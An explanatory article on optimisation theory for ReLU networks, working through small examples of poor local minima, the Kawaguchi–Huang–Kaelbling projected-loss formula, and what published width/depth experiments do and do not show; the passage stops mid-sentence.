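# Width, depth and poor local minima in deep ReLU networks

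## What is a poor local minimum, and why might network size matter?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce the training loss, a measure of its total error on a fixed set of examples. Training can stop at weights that no small change improves, even though very different weights would give the same network a lower loss. This is called a poor local minimum, or sometimes a "bad", "spurious" or "sub-optimal" one. Practitioners have long found large networks easier to train than small ones, and a popular explanation is that size makes poor local minima less harmful. This is plausible, but "less harmful" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs.

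### The network and its loss

The networks at issue are feedforward networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. An input passes through one or more hidden layers of units and comes out as a prediction. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is "on" for an input when the sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The width d is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the depth H is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and no biases (constants that many networks add to each weighted sum), the prediction for an input x is

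$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k \max(0,\, w_k \cdot x),$$

where $w_k$ holds the input weights of unit k and $v_k$ is its output weight.

For their analysis of width and depth, Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, took as the loss half the summed squared difference between predictions and targets:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} (f(x_i) - y_i)^2.$$

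The mean squared error differs from this only by a constant factor, so it has its minima in the same places.

The gradient is the vector of derivatives of L with respect to all the weights. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. It uses only local information, so the shape of the loss surface matters. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey by Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), defines the standard terms. Weights form a critical point if the gradient there is zero, a global minimum if no weights anywhere have a lower loss, and a local minimum if no weights in some small neighbourhood have a lower loss. A critical point is a saddle if some arbitrarily small changes to the weights raise the loss and others lower it. For example, (1 − vw)², the loss of a single linear unit with one target,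 has a saddle at v = w = 0. The gradient is zero there, but the loss falls if v and w both increase a little and rises if they move in opposite directions.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, also distinguish strict from flat minima. A local minimum is strict if every other point nearby has a higher loss, and flat otherwise. Minima in ReLU networks are normally flat, even good ones. Scaling a unit's input weights up and its output weight down by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so even a perfect solution lies on a curve of equally perfect ones.

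ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss has kinks too. A minimum can lie exactly on a kink, where the derivative does not exist. For example, |θ| has its minimum at θ = 0. Kawaguchi and colleagues give this example to show a limitation of their theorems, which cover only minima where the loss is differentiable.

The activation pattern records which units are on for which training inputs. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, represent it as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each unit and a column for each training input. All weight settings that share a pattern form an activation region. Inside a region no unit switches on or off, so the predictions are linear in the input weights when the output weights are held fixed. The kinks lie on the borders between regions.

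### Two inputs, two units

A network with one ReLU and one weight can have a poor local minimum. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) gives the example loss (1 − ReLU(w))², which is 0 at w = 1. For every negative w, the ReLU outputs 0, so the loss is 1 and its slope is zero. Gradient descent starting from w = −1 therefore never moves.

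A slightly larger case has two training inputs, 1 and −1, both with target 1, and a network with one hidden layer of two units, no biases, input weights w₁ and w₂, and output weights v₁ and v₂. A unit with a positive input weight is on for the input 1 and off for −1, and a unit with a negative input weight does the reverse. Of the 16 conceivable activation patterns for two units and two inputs, only four can occur when both input weights are nonzero, one for each combination of their signs.

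Suppose the signs differ, say w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, with both output weights equal to 1. Each unit then handles one input, both predictions are right and the loss is 0. Now suppose that both input weights are positive. Neither unit is on for the input −1, so the prediction there is 0 whatever the output weights are, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This cannot go below 1/2. It equals 1/2 whenever v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1, for instance at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1/2. A small enough change of the weights leaves both input weights positive, so the formula still holds and no nearby point has a lower loss. The point is therefore a local minimum, and it is poor because the same network can reach a loss of 0 with other weights. It is also flat, because the weights that satisfy v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1 with both input weights positive form a three-dimensional surface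 in the four-dimensional space of weights, and the loss is 1/2 everywhere on it. The perfect solutions form a surface of only two dimensions.

The network is wrong about the second input, −1, but that error has no effect on training. In the gradient, the error on each input is multiplied by the derivatives of the prediction for that input, and for −1 those derivatives are all zero because both units are off. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, call such an input a blind spot of the model.

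A second hidden layer can make things worse. Suppose we add one, again without biases, and every weight leading into it is negative. First-layer outputs are never negative, so each second-layer unit receives a sum of zero or less for both inputs and outputs zero, at these weights and at all nearby ones. The network then predicts 0 for both inputs, and the loss is ½(1 + 1) = 1. A unit that outputs zero on every training input is called a dead unit. A dead network is one whose output is zero on every training input because a whole layer is dead.

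No critical point in this task has a loss above 1. Multiplying all the output weights by a common factor makes the loss a parabola in that factor, or a constant. At a critical point, the loss is lowest when the factor is 1, so it is no higher than the loss at factor 0, which is 1. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that in networks with biases, weights that switch off an entire layer for all the data always form a local minimum. This minimum is not global if the first layer has at least three units and some input has a target different from the average target.

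With the squared loss, a network can also get stuck without any blind spots, because it has divided its units badly. Świrszcz and colleagues fit six points on a line with three units. The points fall into two groups, one harder to fit than the other. The better solution spends two units on the harder group and one on the easier group. Reversing this allocation gives another local minimum, in which no point is in a blind spot. For a classification loss, a theorem in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) comes close to ruling out such minima. It shows that at a critical point, any example that still has a positive loss lies on the off side of every active unit.

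It may still be possible to leave a flat poor minimum without increasing the loss. In the two-unit example, one such path starts at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1/2. Lowering v₂ to 0 while raising v₁ to 1 at the same rate keeps the loss at 1/2. The second unit then contributes nothing to the output, so w₂ can move from 1 through 0 to −1 without changing the loss. Raising v₂ from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss to 0.

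Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, prove that something similar holds in general. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the examples differ in some input coordinate, then the loss surface has no poor basins, meaning poor regions surrounded by higher loss. Two units and two training examples just meet the condition. This benefit of width is limited for training, because the way out of the minimum in the example begins with a long flat stretch, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move.

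### Why size might help

A wider or deeper network has more weights, so there are more directions in which the loss might fall. Kawaguchi and colleagues' intuition is that a differentiable local minimum is the best point in a certain local family of solutions, and that the dimension of this family grows with the network. The next section uses this idea to derive a formula for the loss.

Much of the literature uses the word "overparameterised" to state its conditions on network size, but the word has two meanings. In work on a finite training set, it means that the network has more parameters than there are training values to fit. Karhadkar and colleagues, for example, compare the number of input weights with the number of data points. In teacher-student studies, a student network is trained to reproduce a known teacher network, and "overparameterised" means that the student has more hidden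 units than the teacher, as in Zimmermann and colleagues. A student with one more unit than its teacher is overparameterised in this sense however many examples it has to fit. Neither kind of overparameterisation guarantees a good minimum. The two-unit example has four weights and two values to fit, and it can still get stuck at 1/2.

Researchers worried about poor local minima before deep networks became successful. Sun and colleagues recount that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained, in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, that enthusiasts spoke as though getting trapped were rarely a serious problem. In a 2015 review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall that most of the machine-learning community had given up on neural networks in the late 1990s, partly because they believed gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. In a 2007 chapter quoted on a Simon Fraser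 University course page, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun wrote that training from random weights often seemed to get stuck in poor minima or on plateaus, and that the problem looked "particularly dire for narrow networks". In the 2015 review, they and Hinton wrote that poor local minima are rarely a problem for large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start.

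That change of mind came mostly from experience, but there was also a theoretical argument. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, proposed that the main obstacle in high dimensions is saddles. They drew on results from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions of many variables. A critical point can be a local minimum only if the function doesn't curve downward in any direction. If each direction were about equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, this would become exponentially unlikely as the number of directions grew. In the random functions, critical points with higher error have a larger share of directions that curve downward. Critical points far above the global minimum are therefore almost all saddles, and the local minima have nearly the lowest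 possible error.

To test this on real networks, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken versions of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They searched for its critical points with Newton's method, which is drawn to saddles. The critical points with higher error did tend to have a larger share of downward directions. They also had many directions with almost no curvature. The paper warned that training can slow so much on the plateaus around a saddle that the saddle is mistaken for a local minimum.

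The paper is very important historically, but it is weaker as evidence about ReLU networks because the loss of such a network is not a random function. In the two-unit example, no direction leads down from the poor minimum because none of the four weights affects the second prediction. Adding more units of the same sign adds directions, but these don't affect that prediction either, so the coin-toss reasoning does not apply. Świrszcz and colleagues similarly objected that most derivations of this type fail for data sets and models of finite size.

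### Three senses of "less harmful"

Increasing network size could lower the loss at poor minima, reduce their number, or make training end in them less often.

Kawaguchi and colleagues argue that the loss at differentiable local minima tends to fall as width and depth increase, and conclude that such minima are "not arbitrarily poor" outside specially built worst cases. Karhadkar and colleagues instead count activation regions, and show that in mildly overparameterised networks most regions contain no poor minimum.

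Where training ends is a separate question. The teacher-student experiments in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) found many poor minima when student and teacher had equal width, far fewer when the student had one extra unit, and none when it had two or more, for networks of up to 20 units. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) explain a similar effect by showing how extra units change both the stability of minima and how easily gradient-based training reaches them.

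The small example shows how much these measures can differ. With the same two inputs and d hidden units, the best reachable loss when all input weights are positive is 1/2 for every d, so adding units does not lower it. The signs of the input weights define 2^d regions, and only the two in which all signs agree contain a poor differentiable minimum. That is half of the regions with two units and 2 in 1,024 with ten, so by this measure width helps a lot. How often training ends at 1/2 depends instead on where the weights start and how they move. If every weight starts at a small positive value, training will end at 1/2 with ten units or with ten thousand.

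Evidence for one sense is therefore not evidence for another. Ding and colleagues construct poor minima in networks of any width, but say that their result need not mean that wide networks are hard to train. Likewise, a hundred successful runs do not show that poor minima are absent, only that those runs did not end in one. A small share of bad regions is reassuring only if training does not favour them.

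Sun and colleagues split the gap between a run's final training loss and the lowest possible loss into a part that longer training would remove and a part that would remain after unlimited training. Only the second part can be caused by a poor local minimum. A run that stops at a loss above zero may be at a poor minimum, near a saddle point or unfinished, and the final loss alone is not enough to tell which.

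## What is the loss at a critical point of a network of given width and depth?

At any critical point where the loss is differentiable, the loss of a ReLU network equals the error left by a linear regression that fits the targets using the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights as features. A larger network has more of these features. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved this formula and used it to argue that width and depth improve local minima. The short derivation also explains why an extra unit sometimes doesn't reduce the error.

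### The output as a combination of tangent features

Suppose there are m training examples, each with $d_x$ input coordinates and, for now, one target. Let Y be the column of m targets and Ŷ the column of m predictions, so the loss is $L = \tfrac12\|\hat Y - Y\|^2$. The derivatives of the predictions with respect to one weight form another column of m numbers, called a tangent feature. The tangent features are the columns of the Jacobian G, which has a row for each training example and a column for each weight.

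With one hidden layer, let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if unit k is on for example i and 0 if it is off. Away from the kinks, the prediction and its derivatives are

$$f(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k\, a_{ik}\,(w_k \cdot x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial v_k} = a_{ik}\,(w_k \cdot x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_{kj}} = v_k\, a_{ik}\, x_{ij}.$$

The tangent feature of an output weight is therefore the output of its unit. The tangent feature of an input weight is the corresponding input coordinate multiplied by the unit's output weight where the unit is on, and zero where it is off.

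Multiplying each output-weight feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the prediction Ŷ, and so does the same sum over the input weights. Ŷ is therefore always a weighted sum of the tangent features, which means it lies in their span. In a deep network without biases, the same holds for each of the H + 1 layers of weights, because the prediction is linear in any one layer when the others and the activation pattern stay fixed. Averaging over the layers gives the form that Kawaguchi and colleagues use, $\hat Y = \frac{1}{H+1} G\theta$, where θ is the column of all the weights. Ŷ remains in the span when the network has biases, since the output layer alone is enough to put it there.

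### From a zero gradient to a formula

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $G^\top(\hat Y - Y)$. If it is zero, the column of errors is orthogonal to every tangent feature. Ŷ is then a point in the span whose difference from Y is at right angles to the span, and there is only one such point, the orthogonal projection of Y. It is also the point of the span closest to Y. Writing P for the projection, Ŷ = PY, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

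$$L = \tfrac12\|Y - PY\|^2 = \tfrac12\|Y\|^2 - \tfrac12\|PY\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is defined at any weights where the network is differentiable, even if the gradient of the loss is not zero there. This is the projected loss J, the loss that remains after fitting the targets as well as possible with a linear combination of the tangent features at those weights.

J never exceeds L, because Ŷ is one of the points in the span and PY is the closest one to Y. Pythagoras' theorem also gives the size of the gap:

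$$L = J + \tfrac12\|\hat Y - PY\|^2.$$

L and J are equal exactly where the gradient is zero, and they are usually close near a critical point. If σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of G, then L − J is at most $\|\nabla L\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A small gradient alone does not guarantee a small gap, since σ can also be tiny. If a run stops at a loss above zero and L is well above J, the run is not at a critical point, and there is a direction in which the loss falls.

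Kawaguchi and colleagues state their theorem for differentiable local minima, but the proof uses only the zero gradient, so the formula also holds at saddles. Take a single unit, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the targets 1 and −1. At w = (1, 1) and v = 0, both predictions are 0 and the loss is 1. The features of the input weights vanish because v is zero, and the feature of v is the column (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the targets. The gradient is therefore zero and J = L = 1. The point is not a minimum, because changing v to a small ε and w to (1 + 2ε, 1 − 2ε) lowers the loss to 1 − 3ε² + 4ε⁴.

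### One term for each unit

To show the role of size, Kawaguchi and colleagues split the projection into contributions from separate units. They group the tangent features by the unit that the weights lead into. For a unit k in hidden layer l, each feature is the output of a unit in the layer below times the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weighted sum in unit k. This derivative is the sum of the products of weights along every path from k to the output on which all units are active. The output layer's weights form a final group, whose features are the outputs of the last hidden layer.

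The groups overlap, so their separate projections do not simply add up. The Gram–Schmidt process deals with this. It goes through the groups in a fixed order and subtracts from each the part that earlier groups already span. What remains of a group is orthogonal to everything before it, and the squared lengths of orthogonal pieces do add. Let $P_k^{(l)}$ be the projection onto the new directions that unit k of layer l contributes, and $P_{\text{out}}$ the projection onto those that the output layer contributes. Theorem 1 is then

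$$L = \tfrac12\|Y\|^2 - \sum_{l=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{d_l} \tfrac12\big\|P_k^{(l)}\,Y\big\|^2 - \tfrac12\big\|P_{\text{out}}\,Y\big\|^2,$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer l. Proposition 1 is the case of one hidden layer, with a single sum over its d units. If each example has several targets, Y stacks all of them in one column. The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of negative sums, and absolute-value units. It places no condition on the size of the network.

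The subtracted terms are all nonnegative. A wider network has more terms per layer and a deeper one has more layers of terms, which is why the paper labels the sum "further improvement as a network gets wider and deeper". The individual terms depend on the order of the groups, so only the total can be interpreted on its own. For example, if two units have the same features, the earlier unit's term includes their whole contribution and the later unit's term is zero.

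With one hidden layer, the output-layer term is nearly always zero. A unit's output is a weighted sum of its gated inputs, which are the input coordinates with zeros wherever the unit is off. If its output weight is nonzero, the features of its input weights already span that output. Each such unit therefore contributes at most $d_x$ new directions, although it has $d_x$ + 1 weights. One direction is lost because scaling the input weights up and the output weight down by the same factor changes no prediction. In networks of any depth, each hidden unit loses one direction this way, so the rank of G (its number of linearly independent columns) is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call this rank the batch functional dimension, the number of independent directions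 in which the weights can move and change the outputs on the given inputs.

A second consequence holds only for networks with one hidden layer. If no output weight is zero, the span depends only on which units are on for which examples, since the output weights merely rescale the features. J is therefore the same at all such points in an activation region, so the critical points among them all have the same loss. Some regions have no critical point, because the weights that solve the regression may lie outside the region. In deeper networks, the span can shift within a region as the later weights change. Its dimension is more stable, and *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that the activation pattern determines this rank for almost all weights.

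### J in the two-input example

The example with inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, shows what J adds to L. Here Y = (1, 1), so half its squared length is 1.

| Weights | Predictions for 1 and −1 | L | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 1), v = (½, ½) | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w = (1, 1), v = (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w = (1, −1), v = (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| w = (1, −1), v = (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
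| any, with a dead second hidden layer | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both input weights are positive, every tangent feature is zero at the input −1. The features therefore span only the columns (t, 0), so the projection of Y is (1, 0) and J is 1/2. J has this value throughout the region, including at the second row, where the loss is still 1. If the signs differ, the two units' outputs are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the whole space, so J is 0. If a layer is dead, every derivative is zero, so the features span only the zero column and J equals ½‖Y‖².

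The first and third rows have the same predictions and the same loss. The first is a poor local minimum. In the third, the derivative of the loss with respect to the second output weight is −1, so gradient descent will move away from it. The flat path out of the poor minimum crosses from the first case to the third when the second unit's input weight changes sign, where J drops from 1/2 to 0 while L stays the same.

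In the first row, the Gram–Schmidt term is 1/2 for unit 1 and zero for unit 2, because unit 2's features are multiples of unit 1's. Any further unit with a positive input weight also contributes nothing, so the loss stays at 1/2 at every width. A single unit with a negative input weight and a nonzero output weight would contribute the remaining 1/2.

### When every critical point is a global minimum

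If G has rank m, its columns span all possible targets. The projection of Y is then Y itself and J is zero, so any critical point with a full-rank Jacobian has zero loss and is a global minimum. The gradient condition gives the same result, because if G has m independent rows, $G^\top(\hat Y - Y) = 0$ only when $\hat Y = Y$. Karhadkar and colleagues start their counting argument from this fact, which lets them study the rank of the Jacobian over a whole activation region without finding any minimum in it.

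Full rank requires the number of parameters, minus one per hidden unit, to be at least the number of target values. A dataset of 10,000 images in ten classes, with one output per class, has 100,000 target values. In a network with one hidden layer and 64 input pixels, each hidden unit has 74 weights and can supply at most 73 directions, so full rank is impossible with fewer than 1,370 units.

Having at least as many available directions as target values is necessary but not sufficient for the Jacobian to have full rank. The two-unit example has two of each, but its Jacobian has rank 1 when both input weights are positive. However, J can be zero even when the rank is low, if the span contains the targets. A network that fits its training data perfectly has J = 0 whatever the rank, because J cannot exceed L.

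*Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model* (Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling, 2019), a follow-up to the paper on width and depth, gives weights that guarantee full rank in networks whose layers have at least m units. If the inputs are distinct and all have length 1, the i-th unit's input weights can be $x_i$, with a bias slightly above −1. The unit's weighted sum plus bias is then positive only for example i, so the outputs of the m units form m independent columns and the output layer alone can fit any targets. Earlier theorems on heavily overparameterised networks relied on such conditions on a single layer. Theorem 1 covers networks of all sizes from small to very large, but it determines the loss in advance only in the full-rank case.

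### How fast should the loss fall with width?

For one hidden layer, Kawaguchi and colleagues also estimate how fast the loss falls. Their Proposition 2 replaces real data with noise, with every input coordinate and every target drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. They fix the activation pattern before drawing the data.

The proof first strengthens the formula, and here it does need a minimum. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to an input weight is the unit's output weight times c, the dot product of the errors with one gated input coordinate. If the output weight is nonzero, c must be zero. If the output weight is zero, the first derivative gives no information, but the second derivatives do. For the pair of that input weight and the output weight they form the table

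$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & c \\ c & * \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unless c is zero, the loss curves downward in some direction, which cannot happen at a local minimum. So at a differentiable local minimum the errors are orthogonal to all $d_x d$ gated inputs, including those of units with zero output weight. The one-unit saddle above violates this condition, because its gated inputs span both target values but its loss is 1.

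The rest is a matter of dimensions. The proof shows that the gated inputs are almost certainly independent when there are far fewer of them than examples, and that they almost certainly span everything when there are far more. A subspace with r of the m dimensions captures on average a share r/m of the squared length of a Gaussian column. The loss at a local minimum should therefore be close to

$$\Big(1 - \frac{d_x d}{m}\Big)\,\tfrac12\|Y\|^2$$

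when $d_x d$ is far below m, and zero when it is far above. With ten input coordinates and 1,000 examples, this rule has each unit removing 1% of the initial ½‖Y‖², so ten units leave 90% of it and fifty leave half. The targets have no relation to the inputs, so this is the rate at which a network memorises noise.

"Far below" is a strong condition. Proposition 2 requires

$$m \ge 64\, d_x d\, \ln^2\!\big(d_x d\, m/\delta^2\big),$$

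where δ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the activation table restricted to any half of the examples. It measures how far the units' columns of the table are from being linearly dependent. With ten inputs, ten units and δ = 1, m must be about 2.4 million. The best case is not much better. Since the entries of the table lie between −1 and 1, δ² cannot exceed m/2 for any pattern, and even that value leaves a requirement of about 180,000 examples for 100 input weights. At that size the rule predicts that the network removes less than 0.06% of the loss.

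The bound in the proposition also carries a safety factor of $1 + 6\sqrt{t/m}$ and holds with a probability of roughly $1 - 2e^{-t}$. For a probability of 90%, t is about 3, and with 180,000 examples the factor adds 2.4%. This raises the bound above ½‖Y‖², which the loss at a differentiable critical point can never exceed because the terms in Theorem 1 are never negative. Improving on that trivial limit would take about 1.5 million input weights and 22 billion examples, even with the most favourable δ. The weakness comes from the safety factor, and the average of 1 − $d_x d/m$ is exact whenever the gated inputs are independent and the targets are Gaussian.

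Conditions on the activation pattern are a more serious problem. If some ReLU unit is off for half of the examples, its column restricted to those examples is zero, so δ is zero and the proposition does not apply. A unit without a bias is on for about half of any large Gaussian sample, so about every second unit would fail this test. Moreover, the network's real pattern depends on the data. Karhadkar and colleagues give the number of patterns that one unit without a bias can produce on m examples in general position:

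$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d_x-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

For 100 examples with ten coordinates, a single unit can produce about 3.8 trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns. By symmetry, every pattern is equally likely to be achievable on Gaussian inputs, so the chance that a single unit can produce a pattern chosen in advance is about 3 in 10¹⁸. This chance shrinks as examples are added, and the proposition assumes very many examples. The proposition therefore describes a random regression with the right number of features, and it is only loosely linked to the minima a ReLU network can have.

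The zero-loss part of Proposition 2 requires $d_x d \ge 2m \ln^2(md/\delta)$ and $d_x \ge \ln^2(dm)$. Here δ applies to any set of at most d/2 examples and cannot exceed √d. For 1,000 examples with 784 coordinates (a full MNIST image), the width must be at least 238, or about 187,000 input weights. Two units would already have 1,568 gated inputs, more than the number of examples. The data sets in the paper's experiments have 5,000 examples with 10 input coordinates, or 10,000 examples with 64 or 144, and no width satisfies both conditions for any of them.

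### What the formula leaves open

Theorem 1 gives the loss at particular weights, so comparing two network sizes means comparing different weights. If a network with one hidden layer gains a unit while its other weights stay fixed, the old features remain, so the span of the features cannot shrink and J falls or stays the same. But training the larger network will normally change all the weights, and the theorem does not rule out more redundant features at the new weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore expect only that the loss at local minima will *tend* to fall with width. They see redundancy as the main reason it might not, and they computed J at random and at trained weights partly to check for it.

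Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that the rank of the Jacobian on MNIST decreased during training, which is evidence that training makes features more redundant. The number of independent features at the start therefore overstates the number at the end, and counting parameters cannot replace measuring the rank at the weights where training ends. J doesn't necessarily rise when the rank falls, because the lost directions may not be needed to fit the targets.

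The second gap is that there is no guarantee before training. Computing J requires the weights, and anyone with the weights can compute L directly. In advance, we can say little about the loss at a critical point of a network of ordinary size beyond the trivial bound of ½‖Y‖². If the output has a bias, the column of ones is a tangent feature, so the loss at a differentiable critical point is also no higher than that of predicting the average target. Kawaguchi and colleagues leave a better advance guarantee as an open problem, apart from Proposition 2 and a theorem about networks in which some units act linearly on the training data.

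In a follow-up paper, Kawaguchi and colleagues remove several restrictions of the original. They call the linear model in the tangent features at given weights the "induced" model, and prove that at every differentiable critical point, including saddles, the network's loss equals the induced model's lowest loss. The result holds for any convex, differentiable loss, such as cross-entropy, and any network whose last layer is linear. The projection argument doesn't extend to all these losses, so the proof uses convexity. A convex function never falls below its tangent line, so the induced model's loss, whatever its coefficients, is at least the network's loss plus a sum of terms proportional to the gradient, which is zero at a critical point. The induced model can also reproduce the network's output, so its lowest loss equals the network's loss. With cross-entropy, no differentiable critical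 point has a full-rank Jacobian, because the induced model's loss could then come arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite outputs make it exactly zero.

A second theorem in the follow-up gives a stronger result for local minima. Even if the regression also includes the tangent features at all nearby weights that give the same predictions, the loss at a local minimum is the lowest that the features allow. At the one-unit saddle, v is zero, so w can change without changing any prediction. As w changes, the feature of v changes from (1, 1) to columns such as (1.1, 0.9). Together these columns can fit both targets exactly, so the larger regression reaches a loss of 0. The saddle has a loss of 1, so it cannot be a local minimum.

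The enlarged set also makes redundant units less harmful, because they allow more weight changes that leave the predictions the same. But at the poor minimum of the two-input example, all nearby weights with the same predictions still have both units off for the input −1, and the loss stays at 1/2. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that redundancy "remains a valid concern" and that the induced features may be arbitrarily bad or good. The follow-up extends the formula to more networks and losses, but it gives no guarantee before training and does not prove that the loss falls with size.

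It also leaves out minima on the kinks, as the original paper does. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) report in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* that training often visits such points. In one experiment they trained 50 hidden units on five examples, with initial weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss fell in steps, leaving one saddle after about 42,000 passes through the data and another after about 152,000, and then stayed flat until training ended at 500,000. By then the input weights of a group of units had become exactly orthogonal to one of the training inputs, which put those units on the border between on and off for that input. Small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss.

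For networks with one hidden layer, Wu and colleagues define stationary points by a condition on the slope of the loss in every direction instead of a zero gradient, so the definition also applies at kinks. They show that when the network has a single output, a stationary point is a saddle if it has an "escape neuron" and a local minimum otherwise. An escape neuron is a unit with zero output weight that could reduce the error if its input weights turned, like the unit in the saddle example above.

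Part of the regression formula also holds at kinks. The prediction is always differentiable in the output weights, so the errors are still orthogonal to the output of every hidden unit. The loss at any stationary point of such a network is therefore the error of the best linear fit of the targets on the d unit outputs. The errors are no longer guaranteed to be orthogonal to the features of the input weights. With one hidden layer, those features are the reason a wider network has a lower loss in Proposition 1.

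## What do the published values at initial and trained weights measure?

Extra units lower the loss at a critical point only if their tangent features are not redundant. To test for redundancy, Kawaguchi and colleagues computed J for ReLU networks of many widths and depths on four data sets, at random weights and after training. J fell as the networks got wider and deeper, and tended to fall during training too. However, J is not the training loss, and much of its fall with network size could occur even if the targets were noise.

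### The experiment

For the synthetic data set, Kawaguchi and colleagues drew 5,000 inputs with ten coordinates each from a standard Gaussian distribution. They generated one target for each input using a random network with seven hidden layers of 50 units. Its units used tanh, a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and 1.

The other three data sets were random samples of 10,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers from Google Street View). To save computation, the researchers cropped the images and shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels for MNIST and 12 by 12 grey pixels for the other two.

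They then trained fully connected ReLU networks with the same width in every hidden layer, starting from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1/√d. Training lasted 40 epochs (passes through the data) of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. They added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, was 0.01 throughout. On the synthetic data, the batch size was 200 and the momentum 0.9, which gave 1,000 weight updates. On each image set, the batch size was 64 and the momentum 0.5, which gave about 6,250 updates.

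The paper plots the square root of J as colour in pairs of heat maps, one for initial and one for trained weights, with width on one axis and depth on the other. In every pair, J tends towards zero as width or depth grows. Training tended to lower J, although Kawaguchi and colleagues had worried that it might raise J by making the features more redundant. They conclude that the results "partially support" their theory.

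The linear approximation of a network at its random initial weights is the initial predictions plus any weighted sum of the tangent features. The lowest loss this linear model can reach is exactly J, because the initial predictions already lie in the span of the features. Very wide networks can train in a lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that the approximation stays accurate. The heat maps for initial weights therefore show the loss that lazy training would approach if it ran for an unlimited time. The maps for trained weights show the lowest loss that a linear approximation built at the point where training stopped could reach.

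### J can be zero when the loss is high

Take the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1. Let the two input weights be s and −s, and let both output weights be s, for some positive s. Both predictions are then s², so

$$L = (1 - s^2)^2, \qquad J = 0.$$

J is 0 because each unit handles one input, and the two features together can fit any pair of targets. With s = 0.1, the loss is 0.98, barely below the loss of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. With s = 2, the loss is 9. J is 0 in both cases, so a network can have the best possible J before it has learned anything.

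After training, J would measure the loss if the weights were at a critical point, but the paper doesn't show that they were. It reports neither the gradient norm nor L, and 1,000 updates is a short run. SGD with a fixed learning rate also tends to keep moving around a minimum unless the network fits every example. The gradient norm and the smallest nonzero singular value of the Jacobian for each network would have bounded the gap between L and J. Without them, J is only a lower bound on the loss, so a low J at trained weights doesn't show that the loss is low.

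In *Funai Report*, written for a Japanese scholarship foundation, Kawaguchi reproduced the heat maps and wrote that the colour "represents the value of the loss function". He also described them as showing that the theoretical guarantee at critical points improves with size. The second description is more accurate, because J is the value the loss would take if the weights formed a critical point.

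Even a plot of L at true local minima wouldn't be enough to show whether those minima are poor, because that depends on the lowest loss the same network can reach, which falls as the network grows. A narrow network might have a high J simply because it can't fit the data at any weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat zero as the global minimum value, which is reasonable for large networks but not for small ones. Generating the synthetic targets with a tanh network doesn't justify using zero for small networks, since a ReLU network of a given size may not be able to reproduce those targets.

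### How much of the trend is parameter counting?

A network with more independent tangent features can fit more of any target, even one unrelated to the inputs. We can therefore ask what the heat maps would look like if the targets were noise.

The number of independent features is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. In an example from *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has ten weights and four hidden units, so it has at most six independent features. For networks with biases, Grillo and Montúfar prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that some weights and inputs reach this bound whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two.

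For a network with ten inputs, one output, H hidden layers of width d and no biases, the ceiling is

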